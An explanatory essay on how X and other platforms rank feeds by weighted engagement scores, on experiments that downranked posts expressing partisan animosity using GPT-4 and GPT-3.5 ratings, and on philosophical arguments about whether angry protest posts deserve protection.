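# Balancing several values in the ranking of social media feeds

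## How a feed ranks posts and where values enter

Social media platforms such as Facebook, X and TikTok open on a feed, a list of posts that software selects and orders for each user. Far more posts exist than anyone could read, so the order largely determines what people see. Platforms have mostly ordered feeds by engagement, meaning users' visible actions, such as clicking, liking, replying, sharing or continuing to watch. More recently, researchers have built feeds that also serve a societal value, something that benefits a group or society and not only the reader. Reducing hostility between political parties is a prominent example.

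A platform can push such a value too hard. Angry political speech is usually hostile to somebody, and some of it protests against a real wrong, so a ranking system that only moves hostile posts down may bury legitimate protest along with abuse. Chenyan Jia and colleagues identified this danger in a 2024 paper on "societal objective functions" and said the remedy was to balance several values. How a platform might do that depends on how it calculates each post's rank.

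### One load of the feed

X has made an unusually large part of that arithmetic public. It first published much of its ranking code in March 2023, when it was still called Twitter, and released a new version in January 2026. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that on 13 August 2026 X added the working weights and the code that filters posts.

When a user opens the feed, the system first gathers candidate posts. According to the description X (2026) released with its code in May, some come from accounts the user follows, and the rest come from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has engaged with before. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) puts the pool at about 1,700 posts in X's 2025 code. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 release, puts it at a few thousand. The system then removes duplicates,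 old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts by blocked authors or containing muted words.

A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, how likely the user is to take various actions. X's May description lists fifteen of them. Eleven are signs of interest, such as liking, replying to, sharing or lingering on the post. The other four are signs of dislike: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

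The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, a fixed number that sets how much the action counts, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Actions that signal dislike have negative weights, so they lower the score. In August 2026 a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5. Suppose only these two actions counted and the system had to rank a friend's photograph of a new dog against an angry complaint that the governing party has closed the local hospital.

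| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15 |
| Hospital complaint | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.5 × 0.06 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.18 |

The complaint ranks first, although the user is much more likely to like the dog photograph. If X cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 1, the photograph would score 0.11 and the complaint 0.06, and the order would flip without any change in the predictions.

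*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted chances that one viewer will take each action, not counts of past actions. In August, a report had a weight of −234 and a like had a weight of 0.5, which people quickly misread as meaning that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so they need a large weight to have a noticeable effect. A one-in-ten-thousand chance of a report lowers a post's score by about 0.023, while a one-in-ten chance of a like raises it by 0.05.

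X adjusts the basic scores before sorting the posts. Such adjustments are called re-ranking. To keep one author from crowding the top of the feed, the August code reduces an author's second post to 62.5% of its score and the third to 43.75%, with a minimum of 25% for later posts. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. A further step spreads out posts that are too similar. Much of this has to happen after the basic scoring because X's network scores each post without reference to the others, so those scores can't account for properties of the whole feed, such as variety.

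Finally, the system takes the 50 highest-scoring posts, removes any that break rules on matters such as spam or violence, and displays 35. Researchers call the posts shown together in one load a slate.

Outsiders cannot confirm that the code X publishes matches the code it runs. When Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2025 repository, they found 13 places where the live system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. The general method is more certain than the details. Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that X kept the weighted sum when it replaced its prediction model in 2026, but cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 in 2023 to 5. The weights have kept changing since, so any given figure may be out of date. According to Mick, a user who follows each release with the help of an AI model, the weight of a like had risen to 0.708 by early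 December, and that of "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72 (*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*).

### The values already in the sum

An objective function is the formula whose value a system is built to maximize. X's is the weighted sum, with its later adjustments. Platforms value replies as a proxy, a measurable substitute for something harder to measure, such as whether the user found the post worth reading.

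Proxies fail in known ways. Facebook found years ago that people click on headlines they dislike, so it began surveying users about specific posts to help it demote clickbait. Anger is a harder case because Americans say they value positive emotions and mostly post positive things, yet they are more likely to share posts full of anger, disgust or fear. A Stanford-led study concluded that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as a sign of interest, according to *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

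*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, 2023) argues that engagement-ranked feeds already embed values, so adding a societal value does not intrude on a neutral system. The paper uses a definition from psychology, in which a value is a belief about what is desirable, and any rule that puts some posts above others contains such a belief. Engagement formulas, it argues, mostly serve the individual user's agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Users choose what to click (agency), like what pleases them (enjoyment) and keep watching what excites them (stimulation). The formulas do not account for how a post affects anyone else, except where platforms have added specific corrections.

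The same preference affects which changes platforms keep. They try a change on some users and compare how many people open the app each day or month, and how often. Bernstein and colleagues point out that these headline measures also concern the individual's experience, so a change that helped society but made the app slightly less absorbing would tend to fail the test.

This argument rests on what the formulas reward, but *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from the feeds themselves. The researchers let people set how much their own X feeds should favour each of a broad list of values, including caring and achievement, and re-ranked the feeds to match. They then compared the new order with X's order on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average across 188 feeds was 0.06, so the order that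 engagement produces was almost unrelated to the order based on people's stated values. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the feed mirrors what people value, though it does not prove that stated values are the better guide, since people may misjudge what they would enjoy.

Li and Gao distinguish predicting how likely a reply is from deciding how much a reply is worth. The prediction can be right or wrong, but the worth is the platform's choice, which data can't settle. X's code contains many such choices. When two users follow each other, a likely reply between them gets a weight of 20 instead of 5, which favors conversation among acquaintances. The code can also lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers into the feed, which gives newcomers a chance. Leaving a value out of the sum is also a choice, because it has the same effect as giving that value a weight of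 zero.

### Adding a societal value

If a feed is already a weighted sum, a platform can add a societal value as one more term:

score = engagement terms + (weight of the value × value score)

The value score measures how strongly a post expresses or serves the value. Bernstein and colleagues propose to get it from social science, where researchers have spent decades turning vague notions into questionnaires and coding rules that different people apply in the same way. They would start with an established measure and turn it into an automatic rater, for instance by rewriting the questionnaire as instructions to a large language model. They would then check its ratings against those of trained people and put the ratings into the ranking formula. Jia and colleagues use the term "societal objective function" for a measure that has gone through this process and by which a feed can rank posts.

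One measure concerns support for partisan violence. The model gives a post 1 if it finds no sign of the problem, 2 if it finds name-calling or strong emotion without support for violence, and 3 if it finds name-calling, strong emotion and support for violence together. Strong emotion alone can therefore raise a post from 1 to 2, so people with good reason to be angry may get the higher score for expressing that anger, even if they don't support violence.

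Suppose the two posts are also scored for hostility from 0 to 1. The dog photograph gets 0, and the hospital complaint, which blames a party by name, gets 0.4. With a weight of −0.05 on hostility, the complaint falls from 0.18 to 0.16 and still comes first. With a weight of −0.1, it falls to 0.14, just under the photograph's 0.15. Adding a societal value is therefore technically simple. Stanford HAI's *Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a shorter statement of the same proposal, describes the approach as fitting neatly into the way platforms already rank. Choosing the score and the weight is the difficult part.

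### Terms for hostility between parties

Four terms from political science and statistics come up constantly in research on such feeds.

Partisan animosity means negative thoughts, feelings and behaviour towards the other political party. Researchers often measure the feelings with a feeling thermometer, a survey question where people rate how warmly they feel towards a group from 0 to 100. A rating of 10 is very cold and 50 is indifferent.

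Affective polarization is the gap between a person's warmth towards their own party and towards the other. A voter who rates their own party 80 and the other 25 has a gap of 55. If that voter's rating of their own party rises to 90, the gap grows to 65, although they think no worse of the other party.

Researchers often express a feed's effect on people's feelings by dividing the average change by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose thermometer ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a new feed makes them 5 points warmer on average. The effect is 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to a rating warmer than about 60% of the group's. The unit lets researchers compare studies that used different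 scales, but it doesn't measure whether the change lasts or affects what people do.

### When one value outweighs the rest

The formula doesn't limit the weight on hostility. With a weight of −10, the hospital complaint scores −3.82 and the photograph stays at 0.15. The engagement terms total less than 0.2 for either post, so they now affect the order only of posts with nearly the same hostility score. The value then dominates, meaning that the feed's order is almost the same as if the platform ranked by that value alone. Engagement can dominate in the same way, and does so by default in a feed with no other terms.

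Bernstein and colleagues note that some values conflict, some rise together and others hardly interact. Suppose a platform can rate whole feeds for engagement and civility. One feed scores 10 for engagement and 3 for civility, and another scores 10 and 5. Nobody who cares about both values would pick the first, because the second is more civil and just as engaging. A third feed scores 8 and 7, so choosing between it and the second means trading engagement against civility. Feeds like the second and third form what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of options where the platform cannot raise one value without lowering another.

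Stanford HAI's 2023 article expresses the belief that current feeds fall well short of this frontier. It argues that because platforms have never directly modelled most societal values, they could improve feeds on several of them at once before having to trade one off against another. This is more a hope than a finding, although Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite early work in which demoting antidemocratic posts did not measurably reduce engagement.

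The frontier also covers only the values that somebody has scored. The hospital complaint may tell a town something it needs to know, or bring people to a public meeting, but the formula above has no term for either. A feed could score well on engagement and civility while losing both of those benefits, and its designers would see no change in their numbers. Bernstein and colleagues ask, "what might be harmed if an algorithm aims to reduce partisan animosity?" The same question applies to any value a platform might pursue alone.

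## A feed built to reduce partisan animosity

A group of researchers based mostly at Stanford has twice built feeds to reduce partisan animosity, first on a mock website and then on X. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) describe the first feed in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, published in final form in April 2024. They wanted to find out whether a platform could rank posts by their likely effect on animosity as directly as it ranks them by predicted clicks.

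### Turning one value into a score

Jan Voelkel and colleagues had recently tested 25 ways of strengthening Americans' democratic attitudes on 32,059 people, tracking eight attitudes to see what changed. Jia and colleagues based their measure on all eight.

| Attitude | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for party gain |
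| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violent tactics against the other side |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to ignore democratic practices to get one's own side elected |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to cooperation between the parties |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other party's supporters |
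| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Scepticism about facts that favour the other party's view of the world |

Voelkel's questionnaire measures people's attitudes, such as whether they think their party should accept the result of an election it loses. A feed has to score posts, so Jia and colleagues rated how far a post would promote each attitude in its readers. Two of them wrote a codebook, a set of rules for raters, and applied it to 405 political posts from public Facebook pages. They rated each post on all eight attitudes, giving 1 for no sign of the attitude, 2 for some and 3 for a strong presence. The sum of the eight ratings, between 8 and 24, is the post's value score. The two raters' totals agreed closely, at 0.895 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

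For partisan animosity, the raters looked for partisan name-calling and "emotion or exaggeration". They gave a post a 2 if it had one of these and a 3 if it had both. Voelkel's definition includes only dislike. Jia and colleagues added the emotion criterion while working out how to code real posts.

People can't rate every post on a platform by hand, so the team rewrote the codebook as eight prompts for GPT-4, a large language model made by OpenAI. Each prompt names and defines an attitude, lists the factors to look for and states which combinations get a rating of 1, 2 or 3. GPT-4 then returns a rating and a reason for it. The researchers refined the prompts on 205 of the posts and kept the other 200 for testing.

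### Three studies on a mock platform

For the first study, in March 2023, the team built a website called PolitiFeed and recruited 1,380 Democrats and Republicans. The site used the human ratings, to test the feed with the best scoring the researchers could produce. The team randomly assigned each participant to one of seven groups of about 200.

Three groups saw feeds that used the scores. The downranking feed put the highest-scoring posts at the bottom. The other two feeds kept the engagement order, but the remove-and-replace feed swapped high-scoring posts for ones that expressed pro-democratic attitudes, and the warning feed blurred high-scoring posts until the reader clicked on them. Three comparison groups saw posts ranked by engagement, in date order, or balanced between liberal and conservative sources. The last group saw no feed.

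Participants who were given a feed read 60 posts, which took about seven minutes on average. All groups then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer, and the researchers reversed the scale so that a higher number meant more animosity. The table shows how each group's animosity differed from that of the group that read the engagement feed.

| Condition | Difference in animosity (points) | Size in standard deviations |
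|---|---|---|
| No feed | −8.07 | 0.40 |
| Downranking | −4.97 | 0.25 |
| Date order | −4.82 | 0.23 |
| Remove-and-replace | −4.48 | 0.20 |
| Warnings | −3.21 | 0.18 |
| Balanced sources | −0.95 | 0.06 |

The first four differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce gaps so large, but the last two were not. Because the study made 21 comparisons between pairs of groups, a few could look significant by luck, so the result needed replication.

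In this experiment, the date-ordered feed reduced animosity by almost exactly as much as downranking did, without anybody having to decide which posts were hostile. That complicates the case for downranking, especially for a platform worried about burying protest, because date ordering doesn't single out angry posts. Jia and colleagues accept that engagement ranking may itself be the greatest risk, and offer their method to platforms that want to keep control over what users see.

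Andrew Guess and colleagues switched Facebook users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election and found little effect on affective polarization. Jia and colleagues suggest that their own experiment found effects because it gave participants much stronger exposure, with a feed made up entirely of politics, and measured their feelings immediately afterwards.

Republicans who saw warnings averaged 74.7 on animosity, compared with 72.4 for Republicans with the engagement feed. Democrats who saw warnings averaged 75.3, compared with 82.0 with the engagement feed. The paper calls the higher Republican score a backfire among conservatives, but the overall test found no significant difference in how the feeds affected the two parties, so the difference among Republicans could be noise. The evidence that people disliked the warnings is stronger. Participants who saw them felt a greater threat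 to freedom of speech than those with any other feed, by 0.57 to 0.77 standard deviations.

Downranking and removal raised no such concern. That is useful for a platform to know, but it is weak evidence that the feeds treated legitimate speech well, because readers can see a warning label but can't tell when a platform has moved a post out of sight.

Most of the effect came from weak partisans, people who identify only loosely with a party. Removing and replacing posts lowered their animosity by 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 among strong partisans. Downranking posts lowered animosity by 0.29 among weak partisans and 0.22 among strong partisans, but only the figure for weak partisans was statistically significant. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. None of the feeds measurably changed support for undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations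 in areas that vote for the other side.

In the second study, the team compared GPT-4's totals with the human ones on 200 posts it had set aside. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.75, where 1 would mean an identical order. Agreement varied by attitude. GPT-4 gave the same rating as the humans for 90% of posts on support for partisan violence, but for only 56% on biased evaluation of facts.

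The third study, in June 2023, used the automatic scores. Among 558 new participants, average animosity was 74.8 with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the feed that downranked posts using human ratings and 69.3 with the one that used GPT-4's ratings. The effect of the GPT-4 feed was again 0.25 standard deviations. This study had only three groups and a preregistered prediction, so it is better evidence for downranking than the first. Time spent on the feed did not differ significantly between the groups.

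### Ten days on X

Reading sixty political posts in one sitting is very different from ordinary use of social media. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used the same eight attitudes to rerank people's own feeds. Jia was one of the lead researchers, and *Science* published the results. The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer. They installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of posts and reordered it before it reached the screen, so the researchers did not need X's permission.

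They ran the experiment in the summer of 2024. In *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, Jia told Northeastern Global News that the period included Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race and the attempted assassination of Donald Trump.

The scoring was simpler than on PolitiFeed, as Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues explain in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper. A small model first picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5, which is older and faster than GPT-4, then judged whether each post expressed each attitude. The system flagged any post judged to express at least four of them.

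For the first three days, everyone's feed stayed in X's original order. The researchers then ran two experiments at the same time for a week, each with its own control group. In the reduced-exposure experiment, which had 727 participants, the system moved each flagged post down the feed by its position times the number of attitudes it expressed times 10. A post in third place that expressed four attitudes would drop 3 × 4 × 10 = 120 places, more than the 94 posts the median participant viewed in a day.

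"We didn't remove anything," Jia told Northeastern Global News, explaining that the team wanted to avoid concerns about censorship. Participants could still find the flagged posts if they scrolled far enough, but few did. They saw 91% fewer flagged posts than the control group.

In the increased-exposure experiment, which had 529 participants, the system inserted about 11 flagged posts a day that X had recently recommended to other participants with the same political leaning. Exposure rose by 23%. The table shows the effect of each change compared with its control group, on scales from 0 to 100.

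| Outcome | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, surveyed in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, surveyed in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift of about two points to three years of change in affective polarization in the United States. They found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. The estimates are imprecise. For the reduced-exposure group, plausible values for the final warmth effect range from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect might be almost nothing or about twice the estimate. Still, the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected if the flagged posts were the cause.

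How long the change lasts is unknown. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American in *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that the effects might fade or build up over time. The changes in anger and sadness appeared only in the surveys inside the feed, and the survey at the end found no significant effect on either.

The effect on engagement is also uncertain. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. In the 2024 version of the paper, the reduced-exposure group had X open for 42 minutes a day, compared with 47 in its control group, but the difference was not significant.

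These results make it more credible that ranking affects how people feel about the other party, but they do not show whether the system pushed down the right posts. About a third of the political posts that participants saw before the intervention met the threshold of at least four attitudes, which is a large share of political conversation to move out of view. The most common attitudes were social distance, biased evaluation of facts and partisan animosity, and these three tended to occur together with social distrust. A post could therefore be pushed down without supporting violence, undemocratic practices or undemocratic candidates.

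The fall in anger is hard to judge for the same reason. It is a gain if the posts were stirring up contempt over nothing. But if some of them reported a real wrong, people may have been less angry because they heard less about it. The surveys measured how angry people were, but not what they were angry about.

### An angry post under the published rules

Readers can work out what would happen to a protest post from the prompts that Jia and colleagues published. Under the violence rule, strong emotion alone raises a score from 1 to 2, but that rule is only one of eight that count towards the total.

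Consider two invented posts about the closed hospital, with the same facts and the same request:

- Calm: "The governing party closed our hospital, and my neighbour died on the way to the next one. Please join Thursday's march to the town hall."
- Angry: "The governing party closed our hospital, and my neighbour died on the way to the next one! I am sick with rage. Join Thursday's march to the town hall!"

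Neither post insults anyone or supports violence. On the violence rule, the calm post scores 1 and the angry post scores 2, and the extra point is only for rage. Five of the other seven rules also add a point for emotion alone.

| Attitude | Calm post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 1 | 2 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 1 | 2 |
| Support for partisan violence | 1 | 2 |
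| Support for undemocratic candidates | 1 | 1 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | 1 | 2 |
| Social distrust | 1 | 2 |
| Social distance | 1 | 1 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **9** | **15** |

The calm post gets a 2 in the last row because that rule covers discussing a controversial issue from a political standpoint, which most protest does. The rules for undemocratic candidates and social distance don't specify a rating for a post that contains emotion but nothing else on their lists, so it gets the lower rating in the table.

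The six-point gap is wide on a scale from 8 to 24, and it comes entirely from tone. If a rater decided that blaming a party for a death was wording that reduces trust, the ratings for bipartisanship and social distrust would each rise to 3. Social distance would rise to 3 too, because its rule also counts events that damage a community, and the angry post's total would reach 19. A feed sorted by this score would place the calm post, and any political post with little substance, well above the angry one.

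The violence rule also leaves out a serious case. It gives a 3 to posts that combine support for violence with name-calling and emotion, but has no rating for posts that support violence calmly and without insults. A sensible rater would presumably treat such a post as serious, but the rule as written more clearly penalizes angry posts that don't support violence.

Even a language model that followed these instructions perfectly would give the angry marcher the extra points. GPT-4 may have followed them more literally than the people who wrote them did. On support for undemocratic practices, the human raters gave 99% of the test posts a 1, but GPT-4 matched them on only 72.5%, so it must have rated at least a quarter of the posts higher than they did. Jia and colleagues attribute the poor agreement to the rarity of real examples, which made the prompt hard to tune. The emotion clause is another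 possible cause, since many political posts are emotional but very few call for undemocratic measures such as closing polling stations. Models also make errors on particular kinds of protest, such as posts about racism, which is a separate problem.

For the experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues used prompts that no longer mention emotion or exaggeration. This is an improvement, and the threshold of four attitudes gives further protection. The angry hospital post would probably count as biased evaluation of facts, since that prompt still covers taking a political stance on a controversial issue. GPT-3.5 might also label it as partisan animosity and as social distance, whose prompt mentions terms that increase distrust. With only three attitudes, the post would keep its place in the feed. If the writer added "and nobody should make deals with these people again", the post could also count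 as opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and most people would then no longer see it.

Neither team reported how many posts of this kind its feed moved. The experiments measured warmth, emotions and engagement, so they would not have shown whether participants missed news of a local march or knew less about a grievance.

### The authors' warning

Jia and colleagues call for balance among several values in the ethics section of their paper. They write there that "anger and other negative emotions may be appropriate in the face of injustice", and describe protest and debate as a critical part of political discourse. No one can tell from a hostility score whether a particular protester's anger is warranted.

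Bernstein and colleagues, a group that includes Jia, recall an earlier case in which a platform damaged one value by pursuing another reasonable one. Facebook changed its ranking to favour conversation between friends and family, and the change ended up spreading more misinformation.

Neither experiment implemented the balance of values that the paper recommends. The downranking feed on PolitiFeed sorted posts by the anti-democratic score alone. The experiment on X kept the platform's order for unflagged posts, but its penalty for flagged posts was large enough to override almost any engagement score. Using eight attitudes does not create a balance either, because all eight count against a post and none gives it credit for informing people or helping them organize lawfully.

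Testing one value first was reasonable, since changing several at once would have made it harder to tell what caused the drop in animosity. Michelle Lam, who led the PolitiFeed study with Jia, said in Stanford HAI's *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values* (2024) that researchers should try other values and study how they trade off against each other. The paper suggests values such as mental health, self-expression and environmental sustainability, but it doesn't say how a platform should weigh any of them against reducing hostility.

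## Whether anger at injustice deserves protection

Jia and colleagues warned that anger may be appropriate in the face of injustice, which puts them on one side of an old dispute. The Stoics, a school of ancient philosophers, thought that anger always does more harm than good, and some philosophers still hold a version of that view. If the Stoics were right, a feed that buries angry posts loses only the facts in them, which somebody could restate calmly. But if anger at injustice is sometimes appropriate, the feed also loses the value of the anger itself, which no hostility score measures.

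### Anger that fits the facts

In 1965 the writer James Baldwin debated William F. Buckley, a conservative editor, on whether the American dream had come at the expense of Black Americans. Buckley conceded that white Americans discriminated against Black people, but he objected to anger about it, which he said would only bring violence on Black people. Srinivasan (2018), in *The Aptness of Anger*, calls this the counterproductivity critique. She grants for the sake of argument that anger usually makes things worse, and asks whether it can still be the right response.

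She starts from everyday talk. When someone is angry that a friend was late again, the two argue about whether the lateness was a wrong, and hardly ever about whether the anger will help. An unfaithful lover who says "don't get angry, it will only make me cheat more" has supplied a new reason for anger. People therefore treat anger as something that facts can justify, whatever its consequences. Srinivasan's word for justified anger is "apt", and she names four conditions for it:

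- The anger is about a real moral violation, and not just a disappointment.
- The angry person knows about the violation.
- The violation is what actually makes them angry.
- The anger is in proportion to it.

She doesn't offer these as a complete definition, and she sets a fairly low standard. People can be aptly angry without directing their anger perfectly or getting its degree exactly right, just as they can know things without being perfect reasoners.

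Srinivasan compares apt anger to the appreciation of beauty. Someone who knew about every injustice and always acted correctly but felt nothing would be missing something, like someone who knew a painting was beautiful but was unmoved by it. People who express anger also mark a wrong publicly and call on others to recognize it. Victims whose anger would make their situation worse have to choose between responding fittingly and protecting themselves. Srinivasan calls that forced choice "affective injustice", a wrong on top of the original one.

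A ranking system can create this choice. Jia and colleagues' rules would rank the angry post about the closed hospital below the calm one for its tone alone, so a writer who wants the neighbours to see the call to march has to hide their anger. Srinivasan argues that anger is counterproductive largely because of how other people respond to it, and that they could respond differently. A ranking penalty is one such response, so a platform that imposes it can't cite the poor reach of angry posts as evidence that anger doesn't work.

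A blog post, *Amia Srinivasan's contribution to conservative thought* (2022), disputes Srinivasan's claim that people who advise against apt anger owe a special justification. Suppose a late bus has made a job candidate angry, and a friend tells her to calm down before the interview. The friend's reason is obvious and needs no defence. On this view, such advice is suspect only in particular circumstances, such as when the adviser might be serving the other side. That is a fair point against Srinivasan, but it does little to justify a platform in moving angry posts down the feed. The friend leaves the decision to the candidate, whereas the platform makes it for the writer, usually without telling them.

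*Reframing Affective Injustice*, a philosophical reply to Srinivasan, questions whether anger can be apt at all. It accepts that anger is natural and may be permissible or useful, but warns that it can easily lead people astray, even in a righteous cause. A platform that took this view would still need a reason to penalize a marcher for a feeling she is permitted to have.

### The wish for payback

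Martha Nussbaum's 2016 book *Anger and Forgiveness* contains the best-known modern case against anger. She argues that anger normally includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, and that this wish goes wrong in one of two ways. Thomason's review of the book, also titled *Anger and Forgiveness*, explains both. On the "road of payback", the angry person imagines that the offender's pain will repair the damage. Nussbaum calls this magical thinking, because putting a health minister in prison would not reopen a closed hospital. On the "road of status", the angry person wants to bring the offender down to feel less humiliated, which treats every injury as a matter of rank.

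Nussbaum exempts from her criticism of anger what she calls Transition-Anger, which involves no wish for payback and leads straight to putting things right. Prospect's review *Anger and Forgiveness* quotes her summary: "How outrageous. Something should be done about that." In a lecture covered by Victoria University of Wellington's *Anger, and the politics of blame* (2018), she described Transition-Anger as socially valuable, but called anger in general "especially poisonous" when people use it to avoid problems they feel powerless to solve.

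Srinivasan replies that people are often angry without wanting revenge. Someone whose friend has betrayed them may want the friend to recognize the hurt. That recognition may be painful, but the angry person doesn't want the friend to suffer an unrelated harm, such as a broken leg. Roux (2025), in *Calm Down, You'll Make It Worse*, goes further, arguing that requiring victims to move quickly to Transition-Anger is a clear case of affective injustice.

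For a feed designer, the two sides are closer than they look, because Nussbaum and Srinivasan both accept outrage that demands a remedy. The angry hospital post expresses this kind of outrage. Its author is "sick with rage" and asks people to march to the town hall, but doesn't ask for anybody to suffer. The PolitiFeed rules added points for emotion, but neither philosopher objects to emotion itself. A designer persuaded by Nussbaum would instead look for calls for revenge, which can appear even in very calm prose.

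### What anger does

Other defenders of anger say that it is useful. Audre Lorde, a Black American poet, told a women's studies conference that her response to racism was anger. In that talk, *The Uses of Anger* (Lorde, 1981), she called anger "loaded with information and energy" because it shows people what is wrong and moves them to act. She distinguished anger, which aims at change, from hatred, which aims at death and destruction. She also described a white woman who had asked her to say how she felt, but not "too harshly or I cannot hear you". She wondered whether the woman was objecting to Lorde's manner or to the threat that her own life might have to change.

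The philosopher Myisha Cherry, in *The Case for Rage*, a book from 2021, calls this kind of anger "Lordean rage" and argues that the struggle against racism needs it. She separates it from four kinds that she thinks do no good:

| Kind of anger | Whom it blames | What it wants |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue rage | Almost everyone | To cause harm, without hope of change |
| Wipe rage | A racial scapegoat | To get rid of that group |
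| Ressentiment rage | All members of a powerful group | Revenge |
| Narcissistic rage | Those who wronged the angry person | Justice for that person only |
| Lordean rage | Those who take part in racial injustice | Changes in beliefs, behaviour and policy |

Two reviewers doubt parts of Cherry's argument. Pettigrove (2023), in *The Case for Rage*, objects that Cherry shows anger to be useful to the struggle but not essential. He also asks whether Lordean rage is a separate kind of anger or ordinary anger in a person who cares about justice for everyone. Silva, in *Review of Myisha Cherry's 'The Case for Rage'*, is sympathetic but notes that Cherry blames anger's failures on the people who respond badly to it, which doesn't settle the empirical question of whether anger succeeds.

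The broadest evidence comes from *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008), in which Martijn van Zomeren, Tom Postmes and Russell Spears combined 182 effects from earlier research. People who perceived an injustice were more likely to take or support collective action, a medium-sized effect. Feelings about the injustice, such as anger, predicted action better than the judgement alone that a group was being treated unfairly. However, perceived injustice predicted action better when the grievance was a particular event or decision than when it was a lasting disadvantage, such as racial discrimination. This research therefore fits the closed hospital better than the cases Lorde and Cherry had in mind.

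If anger at injustice drives people to act, friendlier relations between groups might make them less likely to act. Tamar Saguy and colleagues tested this in *The Irony of Harmony* (2009). They put students into pairs of groups and let one group in each pair decide how to divide course credits between the two. Before the division, some pairs talked about what they had in common and others about their differences. The students without power expected a fairer share after talking about what they had in common. They didn't get one, because the groups with power favoured themselves just as much after either kind of conversation. In a survey by the same researchers, Arab citizens of Israel with more Jewish friends saw Jews as fairer and supported social change less.

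In *A Large-Scale Test of the Link Between Intergroup Contact and Support for Social Change* (2020), Tabea Hässler and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 12,997 people from 69 countries. Ethnic majorities and heterosexual people who had more contact with the disadvantaged group tended to support equality more, while ethnic and sexual minorities who had more contact with the advantaged group tended to support it less. The size and sometimes the direction of the link depended on how the researchers measured contact and support. In both advantaged and disadvantaged groups, people with more contact tended to be more willing to work with the other group for change. These are correlations, so people who already cared less about change may have made more friends in the advantaged group.

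Feeds that reduce partisan animosity might likewise make people friendlier but less inclined to press a complaint. Neither the PolitiFeed study nor the experiment on X measured support for social change, so nobody knows whether their feeds reduced it. The comparison is also loose, because Democrats and Republicans are not an advantaged and a disadvantaged group in the way that Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel are, and reading fewer hostile posts is not the same as making friends.

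Protest can also put people off. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments in which participants learned about protests by movements on both the left and the right. Participants supported a movement less when its protesters blocked highways or vandalized property than when they protested moderately. In five of the six experiments, participants also became less supportive of the movement's cause. The researchers varied tactics, and a furious post that invites people to a lawful march isn't an extreme tactic, so the experiments give little reason to rank it low.

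In an interview published as Srinivasan and Law (2026), *The Aptness of Anger*, Srinivasan now puts more stress on organization. She says that apt anger most often backfires where no movement exists to channel it, and that movements teach people to direct their anger and avoid being provoked. If she is right, hiding an angry post that also announces a march could be particularly harmful, because it would leave people just as angry but less likely to find the organization that could make their anger useful.

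### Polarization and struggles for equality

Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, apply a similar argument to whole societies. When a group with less power demands equality, it threatens the status of more powerful groups, and some members of those groups react with hostility. The resulting struggle increases polarization while making the country more democratic. They add that white authoritarian governments ruled the South, with the general acceptance of both parties, during the calmer American past that people worried about polarization often take for granted.

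Kreiss and McGregor's main example is Black Lives Matter, which began as a hashtag in 2013. Its spread on social media increased press coverage of police brutality, which drew politicians' attention. In the following years, white Democrats and white Republicans moved further apart on a standard measure of racial resentment, mostly because white Democrats became more favourable to Black Americans. The country became more polarized by the usual measures, but Kreiss and McGregor consider this particular change a good one.

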